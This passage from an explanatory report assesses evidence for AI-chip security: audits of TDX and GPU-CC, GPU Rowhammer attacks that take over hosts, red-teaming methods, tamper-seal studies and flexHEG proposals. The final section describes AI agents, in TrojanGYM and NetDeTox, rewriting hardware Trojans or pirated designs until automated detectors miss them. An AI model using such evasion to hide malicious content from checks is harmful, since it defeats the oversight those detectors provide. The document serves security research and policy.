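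An audit of a chip's security features cannot show whether an AI service uses them safely. Hornetz and colleagues note that Meta uses TEEs for private AI processing in WhatsApp and that Google has also put generative AI into TEEs. Auditors of such a service also have to examine the software inside the protected virtual machine, and a good test of whether they did is whether they checked the tokeniser. Hornetz and colleagues told Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about their attack on the tokeniser in November 2025, so an audit that ended before then may well have passed a tokeniser that leaks.

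Software can fix the leak. The researchers wrote a tokeniser whose memory accesses look the same whatever the prompt contains, and found the slowdown acceptable. A customer of an AI service could ask whether the service has such a tokeniser and whether the auditors tested it.

Chip audits and service audits can also both miss the same weakness. The chip's auditors may exclude side channels because the maker expects software developers to guard against them, while the service's auditors assume that the chip keeps memory private. Both reports could then be accurate even though users' prompts are exposed. The same could happen with a GPU, since none of the three TDX teams examined one and a service's auditors may accept the GPU's attestation report as proof that it is secure.

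### Who chooses and pays the auditors

A common objection to audits is that the maker pays for them. An auditor who embarrasses a client may not be hired again, and the client can steer the auditor away from parts it knows are weak. The client can also choose which reports to publish. Suppose a product has a serious flaw and each audit has a 50% chance of missing it. A maker that commissions three separate audits has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one clean report, which it could publish without mentioning the others.

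If the maker has to announce each audit and its scope in advance, it cannot quietly drop an unfavourable one. Publishing the full report also lets readers see what the auditors tried and what they left out. A summary that gives only the number of findings and the maker's assurance that it has fixed them is much weaker evidence.

Customers can also choose the auditors or do the work themselves, as Google and Microsoft did with TDX. A cloud company has a reason to look hard, because it suffers if a protection it sells turns out to be weak. But it also benefits from a favourable public conclusion, because it sells machines that use TDX. The second Google report includes several points that Intel would probably rather not advertise. For example, Swidowski and colleagues criticise TDX for having no way to notify a virtual machine that the server's firmware has changed, which forces customers to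 trust the cloud company to install updates promptly. They also list a bug that Intel does not plan to fix, because it only allows an operator to shut TDX down. The first report is less complete because it omits, for brevity, some of the issues the team found.

Few buyers are large enough to get the source code from Intel or NVIDIA. A shared scheme could give smaller buyers some of the same assurance. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has set up such a scheme for firmware, called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The maker of a device hires a reviewer that the project has approved. The reviewer signs a short public report that includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware, which customers can use to check whether their own devices run the reviewed firmware.

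SAFE handles firmware versions well, because any change to the firmware changes the fingerprint. The maker still pays for the review, but must choose a reviewer the project has approved. SAFE's short report gives outsiders less to examine than Google's 84-page report on TDX. Each report also applies only to the device it names, so a buyer of AI servers needs one for the GPU's own firmware, even if the network card or storage drive in the same server has a report.

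### How to read an audit report

The scope and the list of materials the auditors lacked are the best place to start, because they determine which flaws the audit could have found. A reader can compare them with the claim that needs support. For example, none of the TDX audits tested the earlier claim that a cloud operator with physical access and $100,000 cannot obtain a customer's model weights. The first team excluded attacks with malicious hardware because it had no machines, and the other two concentrated on software.

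Customers can next check the TDX module version in their attestation report. Intel fixed the second audit's five vulnerabilities in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. An older version lacks those fixes, and a much newer one may have features that the auditors never saw.

The number of flaws found is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on both the quality of the product and the thoroughness of the audit. Descriptions of failed attacks are often more useful, because readers can check the reasoning. For example, Swidowski and colleagues considered whether a host could learn secrets by making a counter in the migration code run through all its values and start again, and calculated that this would take about 2,285 years. A statement that auditors found no problems in an area doesn't show whether they spent an afternoon or a month on it.

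Severity scores need adjusting for TEEs, because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that require administrator rights, which are the attacks TDX is designed to stop. Hania and colleagues scored the forged attestation data at 6.0, or Medium, although the attack breaks TDX's central guarantee. The same formula would give 7.7, or High, if the attacker needed no special rights. A buyer who does not trust the operator should therefore check what each attack achieves, including those rated Medium.

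The auditors' recommendations are also useful, because a maker can repair every reported flaw without removing the cause. Google's second team noted that each new feature gives attackers more code to attack, even on servers whose customers never use the feature. They proposed letting operators switch off unused features for a whole server, and having attestation reports show when this has been done. They also recommended rewriting the TDX module in a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors.

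## What do researchers find without the maker's help?

Independent researchers choose their own targets and have no client who can limit the scope or hold back the report. But they usually lack source code and design files, so they first have to figure out how the chip works. Their findings are therefore good evidence of the flaws they describe, but provide little evidence about the parts the researchers could not see.

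Gu and colleagues wrote the main independent study of GPU-CC. Researchers at the University of Toronto have shown that ordinary programs can corrupt the memory of some NVIDIA GPUs.

### Reconstructing a closed system

Gu and colleagues name three obstacles to studying GPU-CC. NVIDIA has published no full specification, and its patents are worded broadly enough to cover many designs. Most components are closed, since the firmware is inside the GPU and much of the software is available only as compiled programs. The system is also complicated, because NVIDIA added encryption to older software that already moved data in several separate ways.

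The team used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. Their monitoring code worked only in the drivers whose source code NVIDIA had published. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, is closed-source, so they replaced an encryption library that CUDA calls with their own version and logged which keys were used. With these methods, researchers can see what enters and leaves the GPU but not what the firmware does inside it.

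The scan of the control registers had the same limit. With GPU-CC on, nearly all positions read as zero, and an outsider cannot tell whether the firewall is hiding a register at a given position or no register exists there. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the 1,042 positions that still returned a value do and why operators need them. Someone with NVIDIA's internal register list could probably answer quickly.

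### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

Because the operator can read and change the bounce buffer between the virtual machine and the GPU, everything sensitive in it should be encrypted, and the receiver should be able to detect any alteration. Gu and colleagues identified six data paths and assessed both protections on each:

| Path | What it carries | Can the operator read something? | Can the operator alter something? |
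|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's instructions and the replies | Confirmed: message headers | Possible, low risk: order of commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data the driver reads or writes in GPU memory | Possible, low risk: size of a transfer, from its timing | No problem observed |
| Memory-fault reports | Records of failed memory accesses | Possible, low risk: when a fault occurs | No problem observed |
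| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | Confirmed: control signals of the set-up channel | Possible, low risk: the same signals |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase memory that a program has freed | Confirmed: the orders and completion signals | Possible, low risk: completion signals |
| CUDA | The customer's data, model weights and programs | Unknown | Unknown |

A confirmed leak here means the operator can read unprotected information about the GPU's activity. Gu and colleagues did not report recovering customer data or weights, and they did not build a complete attack from their findings.

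The leak in the GSP commands is probably the most informative. The driver encrypts the content of each command but not the header, and for longer messages the header can reveal the type of command with high accuracy. An operator could use this to follow part of what a customer's program is doing. The operator can also change the markers that each side uses to track which message comes next, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Forging the content of a command would require the session key.

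The evidence for a timing leak is weaker. The team recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An operator might therefore be able to tell large transfers from small ones, but the team did not test whether this would reveal anything useful.

On the unified-memory path, an operator might direct the security processor SEC2 to the wrong commands, but SEC2 checks the signature on each command, so it should reject any that the operator has written or altered. The signals that report that memory has been wiped have no such protection, because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt its replies. A forged signal might lead the driver to treat memory as erased before it is, though Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate this.

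The researchers could not assess the path that matters most to a model owner. They saw the CUDA software fetch the expected encryption keys, which fits NVIDIA's account of how GPU-CC protects data, but they could not check whether the software encrypts everything it should. They call their description of this path "reasoned speculation". The study therefore neither supports nor refutes the earlier claim that an operator cannot obtain a customer's model weights.

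Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. They do not report whether NVIDIA responded or fixed anything. They recommend encrypting the headers and control signals, and making the duration of transfers independent of their size. NVIDIA changed one of the paths while they were studying it. Newer drivers reserve two keys for memory wiping. One is still unused, and the researchers suspect that NVIDIA may later use it to encrypt the wiping orders.

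Some of the leaks may also exist on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Gu and colleagues did not test Blackwell, but they note that both generations still exchange encrypted data through shared memory, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590. NVIDIA plans to let the GPU access a virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link, which would remove the need for this shared memory.

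### Flipping bits in GPU memory

The Toronto researchers attacked the memory chips instead of the protocols. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row very often can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits change. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program alter data that it has no permission to write, without anyone touching the machine.

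Researchers have known of Rowhammer in CPU memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU (one with its own memory). They attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card uses GDDR6, a type of memory designed for graphics cards. They flipped eight bits across the four memory banks (subdivisions of a memory chip) that they targeted.

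Eight bit flips were enough to damage the five image-recognition models the team attacked, and a single flip in the right place reduced accuracy by 56 to 80%. The attacker only needed to run an ordinary program on a GPU shared with the victim. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and later recommended that customers turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair small errors.

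Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used bit flips on the same type of card to alter the page tables, which record what memory each program may use, and so gained access to all of the GPU's memory. They stole cryptographic keys from another program, read a language model's weights, and tampered with code so that a model's accuracy fell to zero. They then exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain full administrator rights on the host computer.

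The takeover worked even when the host had switched on its IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It did not work with ECC on. But Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with ECC off by default, probably because ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid the team a $600 bounty, a small sum for an attack that gives an ordinary user control of a server.

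### What error correction changed

In Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, the Toronto researchers defeated ECC as well. They found a much more intensive way to hammer the memory and tried it on four workstation cards:

| Study | Cards on which bits flipped | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Result with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 | Not tested |
| *GPUBreach* | A6000 | 45 | Attack does not work |
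| *GPUThor* | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 | Crashes and takeover of the host (tested on the A6000 only) |

The ECC on these cards protects each 16-byte (128-bit) block separately. It can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the GPU flips a fourth bit and reports the error as corrected.

A simple calculation shows why ECC was enough against the first attack but not against the latest. If flips occur independently and p is the share of bits that flip, then:

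expected blocks with two flips = number of blocks × (128 × 127 ÷ 2) × p²

The 2025 attack caused 16 flips per gigabyte. At that rate, fewer than one in 10,000 cards with 48 gigabytes would be expected to have a block with two flips. On the same type of card, the newer attack caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, roughly 7,000 times as many. The expected number of blocks with two flips grows with the square of the flip rate, so it rises about 50 million times. The formula predicts about 48 such blocks in the four banks the team attacked with ECC off, and the team found 53.

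With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the A6000 detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. An attacker could cause about one such crash an hour. Within 18 hours, the card reported that it was defective and eligible for replacement.

The unrecognised error let the team gain full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors could also be enough, because programs kept running for up to 10 milliseconds after detection, but attacking the host then required the IOMMU to be off. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. The attacker needed no special rights, though the team assumed that nobody else was using the GPU.

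ECC is still worth having, because the new method needed only 1.1 minutes to take over the A6000 with ECC off, but several days with it on. A cloud company that watches its error counters could notice the attack in that time, although the researchers warn that the counters become unreliable after a few thousand errors. NVIDIA asked the researchers not to publish before 25 August 2026, when it planned to release a security notice.

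### Are data-centre chips affected?

NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs, including the H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the GPU's package. None of the three studies flipped bits in a GPU with HBM. *GPUThor* tested one such card, the A30, and the attack failed. It also failed on several newer cards with other types of memory, such as the L4 and L40. The researchers did not report testing an A100 or H100.

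The attack's failure on the A30 is weak evidence that GPUs with HBM are safe. The team tested only one gigabyte of each additional card, using methods developed for other memory. They think the cards may have different defences that require a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable at all. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests with special equipment in which bits in HBM2, an older version of HBM, began to flip after about 20,000 activations of a row. The threshold for DDR4, a common type of CPU memory, was about 10,000. HBM2 is therefore vulnerable in principle, although its defences inside a working GPU may be sufficient.

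According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA suggested in a 2025 notice that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs might be affected. Newer data-centre GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which would limit crashes. But *GPUThor* predicts that unrecognised errors would still allow a takeover if someone found a way to cause them.

*GPUBreach* also lists the effect of bit flips on GPU-CC as "unknown". The attacker in GPU-CC's threat model is the operator, who should not be able to run programs on a customer's protected GPU. Rowhammer is a more direct threat where customers share a GPU, or where an operator has to protect a server from its customers. An owner who wants to evade an export restriction can run any program on the chip, but none of the three teams tried to defeat such a restriction.

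### What secrecy does to the evidence

In their study of GPU-CC, Gu and colleagues found at least a minor weakness on each of the five paths they could examine through open-source drivers. They found none on the closed CUDA path, because they could not see enough of it. A count of known flaws can therefore mislead, since it would make the CUDA path look the safest.

The number of weaknesses found also depends on how many researchers look for them. Gu and colleagues cite twelve works on weaknesses in the CPU protections, but the recent research on GPU-CC that they cite is mostly about making it faster. GPU-CC may be stronger, but it may also have been studied less because it is newer, runs on expensive servers, and has closed firmware, whereas Intel has published the source code of its TDX module.

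Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a buyer thinks a chip has a 20% chance of being robust. If ten teams examine it independently, and each has a 20% chance of finding an exploitable flaw if there is one, all ten would miss it about 11% of the time. If none found a flaw, the buyer's estimate would rise to 70%. If secrecy left only two teams, each with a 5% chance, both would miss the flaw 90% of the time, and the buyer's estimate would rise only to 22% if neither found one.

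These numbers are invented. Real teams often try similar ideas, so ten teams provide less evidence than the calculation suggests. Buyers also rarely know how many teams have tried, because researchers seldom publish failed attacks. *GPUThor* is a useful exception because it lists the cards that resisted its attack.

GPU memory had no known Rowhammer attacks before 2025, partly because so few people could look for them. *GPUHammer* attributes the lack of earlier studies of GDDR6 to the absence of open test equipment. After the Toronto team showed that an attack was possible, four more followed in little more than a year, two of them from other groups. The memory in an A6000 bought in 2024 was just as vulnerable then as it is now, but a buyer who searched for published attacks would have found none.

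### Does secrecy keep attackers out?

Secrecy gives customers some protection, as a maker can argue, because it makes attacks harder. The Toronto team had to work out how addresses correspond to rows of memory, which NVIDIA does not disclose even to a machine's administrator. They also had to infer how its ECC works, and each memory bank took a day or more to test. Gu and colleagues had similar difficulties and never got inside the CUDA path. An attacker without inside help would have to do the same work.

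But most of this cost arises only once. In the earlier formula for the cost of an attack, secrecy mainly increases R, the cost of development, and has little effect on c, the cost of applying the attack to each additional chip. The Toronto researchers published their code, and each later study built on the one before. On the A6000 with ECC off, a takeover took 21.9 hours with the 2025 method and about a minute with the 2026 method. A maker cannot restore secrecy after researchers publish such work or internal documents leak.

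How much secrecy helps also depends on the attacker's budget. If secrecy added $500,000 to the cost of developing an attack, it would stop the operator in the earlier claim about model weights, who has $100,000. The owner who wants to evade an export licence has $10 million and would spend only 5% of it on the added cost. A state could steal the documents or hire former employees. University researchers often have less money than that owner or a state, so secrecy may exclude many of the people who would report a flaw while doing little to stop the most dangerous attackers.

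Secrecy can also leave a flaw unfixed for longer, as it probably did with AMD's microcode check. It reduced the number of people who could exploit the mistake, but also the number who could warn AMD about it.

Secrecy is easier to justify when it is temporary. NVIDIA asked for a delay of about seven months before the code for the first Rowhammer attack was published, and about four months for the latest. Customers still learn of the problem after such a delay, but if a design stays secret permanently, they cannot measure how well it protects them. The keys in a chip have to stay secret permanently, but a well-designed feature should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything else about it.

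### What outside researchers need

Better documentation would be the easiest improvement. NVIDIA could describe the exposed registers, the messages between the processors, and the ECC scheme without revealing any keys. A list of what each exposed register does would let researchers check whether any gives the operator too much control.

Debug access would let researchers watch the control processors at work, which Gu and colleagues could not do. But an attacker could use the same access to extract secrets. A maker could reduce this risk by supplying research chips with their own test keys. Attestation services would reject these chips, so nobody could pass one off as a normal GPU.

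Researchers' access to hardware also limits what they can learn. Three of the four cards that *GPUThor* found vulnerable were rented from a cloud company that did not let the researchers switch on ECC. *GPUThor* therefore tested ECC only on the researchers' own A6000 and estimated how the more vulnerable A5000 would behave with ECC on. Makers or cloud companies could lend researchers a complete server with administrator rights, which a rented virtual machine does not give them. Researchers studying physical attacks would also need chips they are allowed to destroy.

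Researchers need legal protection because taking firmware apart may breach a licence agreement or, in some countries, laws against bypassing technical protections. Intel promises not to sue people who follow its bounty rules. A broader promise would cover good-faith research on any hardware the researchers own or have permission to test, including attacks that earn no bounty. It should also allow them to publish after a fixed period, even if the maker disagrees with their findings.

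Open firmware would help most with the parts that outsiders currently cannot see. The maker could publish the source code and still have the chip accept only firmware the maker has signed, so owners could read the code but not replace it. Researchers would also need to compile the code into exactly the same file as the maker's, so they could compare its fingerprint with the one in a chip's attestation report. Without that check, they might spend months examining code that differs from what the chip runs.

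## What does third-party red teaming show?

In red teaming, a team plays the attacker and tries to reach a set goal within a set budget. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, traces the practice to military exercises. Unlike an auditor, who reports every flaw in the agreed parts of a product, a red team needs only one way to reach its goal. It can ignore most of the product, combine several minor flaws, or, if the rules allow, attack the maker's firmware-signing process instead of the chip.

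If a red team succeeds, the claim under test is false. If it fails, we know only that one team with one budget could not disprove the claim. How strongly that supports the claim depends on the team's skill and resources.

### From the claim to the re-test

The sponsor of a test first chooses the security claim to test, such as the earlier one about export licences, in which the attacker owns 1,000 chips and has $10 million and two years. The sponsor then has to give the red team the same access, money and time as this attacker, or state how much less the team had.

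Few sponsors will spend $10 million on a test, but they can get more from a smaller budget by giving the red team what a real attacker would eventually obtain, such as source code, design documents, or chips without their outer enclosure. The team can then spend its time on the remaining defences, but it has to estimate what the skipped work would have cost.

*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005), a paper from outside the chip industry, publicly describes in detail how to run an attack. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent about 15 years breaking these seals. The paper lists 12 steps. The team first learns how people really use the device, which often differs from what managers and vendors believe. It experiments, collects ideas for attacks without criticising any of them, and only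 then decides which to develop. In the last four steps, it perfects the attacks, demonstrates them, tests them rigorously, and tests the countermeasures. Sponsors rarely pay for these four steps because they are expensive, hard to make realistic, and prove that weaknesses exist, which makes managers uncomfortable.

Sponsors also tend to supply too few samples. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, report that clients often gave them a single seal and wanted it back undamaged, whereas a good assessment needs dozens or even hundreds. A short calculation shows why numbers matter. If a team tries an attack on n chips and fails every time, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

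highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails on all n chips that a red team tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 6% for 50 chips, 26% for 10 chips and 95% for one chip, so a single failed attempt rules out almost nothing. The bound also applies only to the attack that the team tried, at the level of skill it had reached.

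Once the maker has repaired what it can after the attack, the red team should test again. Johnston and Garcia warn that a countermeasure can introduce new weaknesses and that sponsors rarely order a second assessment after making changes.

### What to measure

A red team can refute a security claim by breaking the chip, but a buyer concerned about a different attacker also needs to know how hard the attack was.

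| Measurement | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Time to devise the attack, and time to carry it out | Separates the cost of development (R in the earlier formula) from the cost per chip (c) |
| Money spent, including wages | Comparison with the budget in the claim |
| Skill and inside information | Estimating how many people could do the same |
| Equipment | Whether an attacker could buy or rent it, and get it into a data centre |
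| Success rate and chips destroyed | Whether the attack pays for an owner of many chips |
| Traces left | Whether an inspector would notice |
| Results on other chips | Whether the attack is a class break |

How dangerous a given success rate is depends on the attacker's goal. If an attack works on 20% of chips and ruins the rest, a thief who can try it on ten chips that all hold a model's weights has an 89% chance of getting them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An owner who wants to run 1,000 chips without a licence would end up with about 200 working chips and 800 ruined ones, and so would probably not try.

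Johnston and Garcia use a four-level scale to rate how hard it is to find traces of a defeat. A defeat at the lowest level fools an inspector who follows the normal procedure. At the second level, it fools one who examines the outside unusually carefully, and at the third, one who also examines the inside. At the highest level, even the best forensic methods would find nothing. They placed about 15% of 289 demonstrated defeats at the highest level, but conceded that nobody can prove that no method would detect them. A report on a tamper-evident chip could use the same scale, since "tamper-evident" means little until someone specifies how closely the inspector will look.

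Johnston and Garcia also want assessors to state their qualifications and any conflict of interest, and to publish a summary without the sensitive details. Outsiders could then judge how thorough the work was without learning how to repeat it.

### Physical tests on a large, hot chip

There are three kinds of physical test. Testers can observe a working device by measuring signals it leaks, such as its power use or the traffic on its wires. They can disturb it to cause an error they can exploit. Or they can open the package to image, probe or alter the circuits. Observation usually leaves the chip working. Disturbance can damage it, and a team that opens packages will probably ruin several chips while it learns.

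AI chips are awkward to protect against these attacks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines the problem for flexHEG, a proposal to put each AI chip, or a group of them, in a secure enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks how the chips are used. Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades, but AI chips give off much more heat, up to 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200. An enclosure that sits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. One that also surrounds the cooler has to let air or heat through, and attackers might get in through openings for air or liquid.

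A designer could instead enclose a whole rack of servers, which requires fewer changes to the chips. But technicians will want to open the enclosure to replace failed chips, and an attacker who gets through it once reaches all the chips inside.

Heat and density also hamper testers. The cooler covers the part they want to reach, but the chip needs cooling while they work on it. The control processors that guard the keys are a tiny part of a chip with many other active circuits, so their signals may be hard to pick out. These obstacles slow attackers too, but an attacker with two years can overcome more of them than a team with two months. If a short test fails to break the chip, the reason may therefore be the difficulty of handling the chip more than the strength of its protection.

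Petrie and Aarne conclude from public sources that states can probably get past even the best enclosures, though doing so is very difficult and the cost per device is hard to estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assumes the cost is high and calls editing or probing thousands of chips individually economically implausible, even for very capable attackers. That is reasonable for attacks that open every package, but less convincing for observation, since the equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000 and could be moved between servers. The cost per chip is one of the most useful things a red team could measure.

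### The Los Alamos seal tests

The largest body of measured results on physical protection concerns seals, which are much simpler than chips. A seal is meant to show that someone has opened a container, not to keep them out. Defeating it means opening and resealing the container, with the old seal or a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. The results matter here because Petrie and Aarne suggest seals, locks and cameras as a quick way to make existing AI data centres tamper-evident.

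Johnston's team defeated every seal it studied in detail, using cheap, simple tools that almost anyone could get. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reports on the first 94 designs. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports on 244, which probably include the first 94.

| | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Seal designs | 94 | 244 |
| Attacks demonstrated | 132 | 393 |
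| Attacks covered by the figures below | All | The fastest on each seal |
| Time to carry out an attack | Mean 4.3 minutes | Mean 1.4 minutes, median 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | Mean $56 | Mean $78, median $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack on another seal | Not given | Mean $0.62, median $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | Not given | Mean 2.3 hours, median 12 minutes |

The two mean times are not comparable because the later one excludes the slower attacks. Both are for practised attackers, and Johnston says that becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than thinking of it.

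Price was a poor guide to security. In the 2006 data, each extra dollar in a seal's price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it, and electronic seals did little better than cheap mechanical ones. Johnston and Warner (2010) report in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* that more than half of the 244 seals were in use for critical applications and that 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

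The evidence that these attacks would fool an inspector is weaker than the headline suggests. The team proved this in rigorous blind tests for only 7% of the 393 attacks. For another 7%, users examined attacked seals less formally and noticed nothing. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing led users to accept that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team had no user to test against and relied on its own judgement. The team also had a reason to think badly of ordinary seals, since it was developing an alternative.

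One blind test supports the team's view. At a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper-detection experts examined packages, some of which a student on the team had opened with simple methods. The experts did statistically no better than guessing.

Johnston estimated that 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, usually a change in how people install and inspect the seal. But *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that users almost never made such changes.

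### What carries over to chips

Seals on AI servers would be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. At the median time of 43 seconds per seal, one person could defeat 10,000 seals in about 120 hours, or three working weeks, and the supplies would come to about $900 at the median marginal cost. Petrie and Aarne concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they expect that an owner would find it hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. Given how quickly and cheaply seals can be defeated, they would add little to the chance of detection, which would depend on cameras and guards, and on whether the owner controls them.

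*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends tamper evidence like the International Atomic Energy Agency's for states that might attack their own chips. The comparison is fair for the agency's system as a whole, which also includes inspectors and cameras, but the tamper-evident seals are probably the weakest part of that system.

The attack times for seals do not apply to the chip. Getting past a seal only gives an attacker access to the server, and extracting a key or defeating a licence check is separate work that may take months. An attacker who spoils a seal while practising can get another for a few dollars or for free, but a mistake with a chip can destroy it. Almost all of the first 94 seals also had no power supply, whereas a chip enclosure can contain sensors that react at once, without waiting for a person to inspect it.

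Johnston's preferred remedy, the "anti-evidence" seal, is close to what chip designers now propose. It stores a secret from the start and erases it when someone opens the container. This leaves the intruder nothing to hide, whereas an ordinary seal has to store the evidence of tampering until someone looks, which gives the intruder time to hide it. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that work on this principle. The chip would derive its key from physical properties of the enclosure wall, so damage to the wall would destroy the key. The chip could then no longer sign valid reports, and their absence would signal the tampering.

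Sensors that trigger a response can also raise false alarms, and Johnston and Garcia explain that a detector that misses fewer real attacks will usually raise more of them. If the response is to erase keys or disable the chip permanently, each false alarm is expensive. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 chips per year, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about ten chips a year, and the operator would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive. A red team should therefore attack the enclosure with the sensors set to the sensitivity that operators will use.

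Johnston holds that an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities is worthless and should be redone. That makes sense for seals, because if every known seal can be defeated in minutes, a team that fails to defeat one is probably not very good. For a chip with a precise claim and a stated budget, a team's failure can be evidence that the chip withstands attack, provided that the team has shown it can succeed on other targets. A sponsor could check the team's ability by including a few chips with a known weakness and seeing whether the team finds it.

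### Proposals for AI chips

CNAS proposes putting the American cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of testing the features through red teaming, a bounty and a public prize. It sees these tests as part of a gradual rollout, in which governments first rely on the features in settings where attackers are weak, and extend them to harder settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China, only after substantial testing.

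FlexHEG sets a higher standard because rival states would have to trust the same device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts from each side examine the design documents and source code and ask the reason for every decision. Laboratories would take apart sampled parts to check that they match the documents. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security, and hope the components will be "thoroughly red-teamed" by the time governments require them.

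Physical tests would be especially important. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that mathematical checks work to some extent for firmware and chip logic but much less well for physical defences. They want someone other than the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor, and to test a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000 much more extensively. Testers would feed the sampled devices unusual inputs, check that tampering triggers the self-disabling mechanism, and image the circuits. Security researchers could also obtain randomly selected devices to attack.

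Like the inspections described earlier, sampling catches large-scale sabotage better than small-scale sabotage. A sample of one in 1,000 devices has a 63% chance of including an altered one if 1,000 were altered, but only about 10% if 100 were. The testers would still have to recognise the alteration. Sampling also doesn't help detect a flaw in the approved design, because the flaw would be present in every device and look correct.

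A rival's testers have a strong reason to look for flaws, but not always to report them. A state that finds a way to bypass the shared enclosure might keep it secret for use on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss a design that changes these incentives, in which each bloc builds the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Each bloc would then want its enclosures to resist tampering, so it would have good reason to attack them before delivery and fix any flaws it found. With a single shared design, mixed teams and independent researchers who are free to publish would provide some protection against a state concealing flaws.

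Petrie and Aarne estimate that a first tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, within a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Their plan calls for red-team tests of the enclosure "ideally" and of the guarantee processor "if possible". Johnston's experience suggests that a sponsor short of money will drop these tests.

As of October 2026, no government appears to have published a red-team test of an AI chip's hardware security features, and no public prize of the kind CNAS proposed appears to have produced results. DARPA's contest covered experimental processors, not AI chips. TEE.fail was close to a red-team test because the researchers had a goal, reported their costs and got past NVIDIA's attestation, but they did so through the CPU rather than the AI chip, and nobody had set them a budget.

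One published trial did involve a GPU. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the description of a conference talk, reports eight attempts to destroy a chip, as an enclosure might do on detecting an intruder. The test chip was an NVIDIA P100, a model several generations old, and the set-up varied between attempts. Four attempts clearly destroyed the chip, one only dislodged it, and the other three left it intact or had little clear effect. The trial shows that such a response can work but can also easily fail. It did not test whether an attacker could avoid triggering the response, which is what a red team would try first.

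### What AI systems change

AI systems that search for flaws make some tests cheaper, but the evidence for chips is still narrow. Gemini found flaws in the TDX module during Google's second audit, which shows that such systems can find flaws in low-level security code. Other results involve chip designs, but they concern evading automatic checks rather than finding flaws.

*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes two systems that test detection programs by trying to evade them. TrojanGYM tests programs that look for hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a design. An AI agent writes a Trojan, software confirms that the design still functions, and a detector scores how suspicious it looks. The agent then uses the score to rewrite the design so that the detector misses the Trojan, and it succeeded 83% of the time. NetDeTox tests programs that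 recognise pirated designs. It replaces small groups of circuit elements, and it evaded detection in 90% of test cases.

Both systems show that when an automatic detector finds nothing wrong with a design, this is weak evidence that the design is safe if the designer had a similar tool and wanted to hide something. That would matter for flexHEG if one bloc relied on such detectors to check another's design. Both systems worked on design files, so they do not show that AI can break a finished chip.

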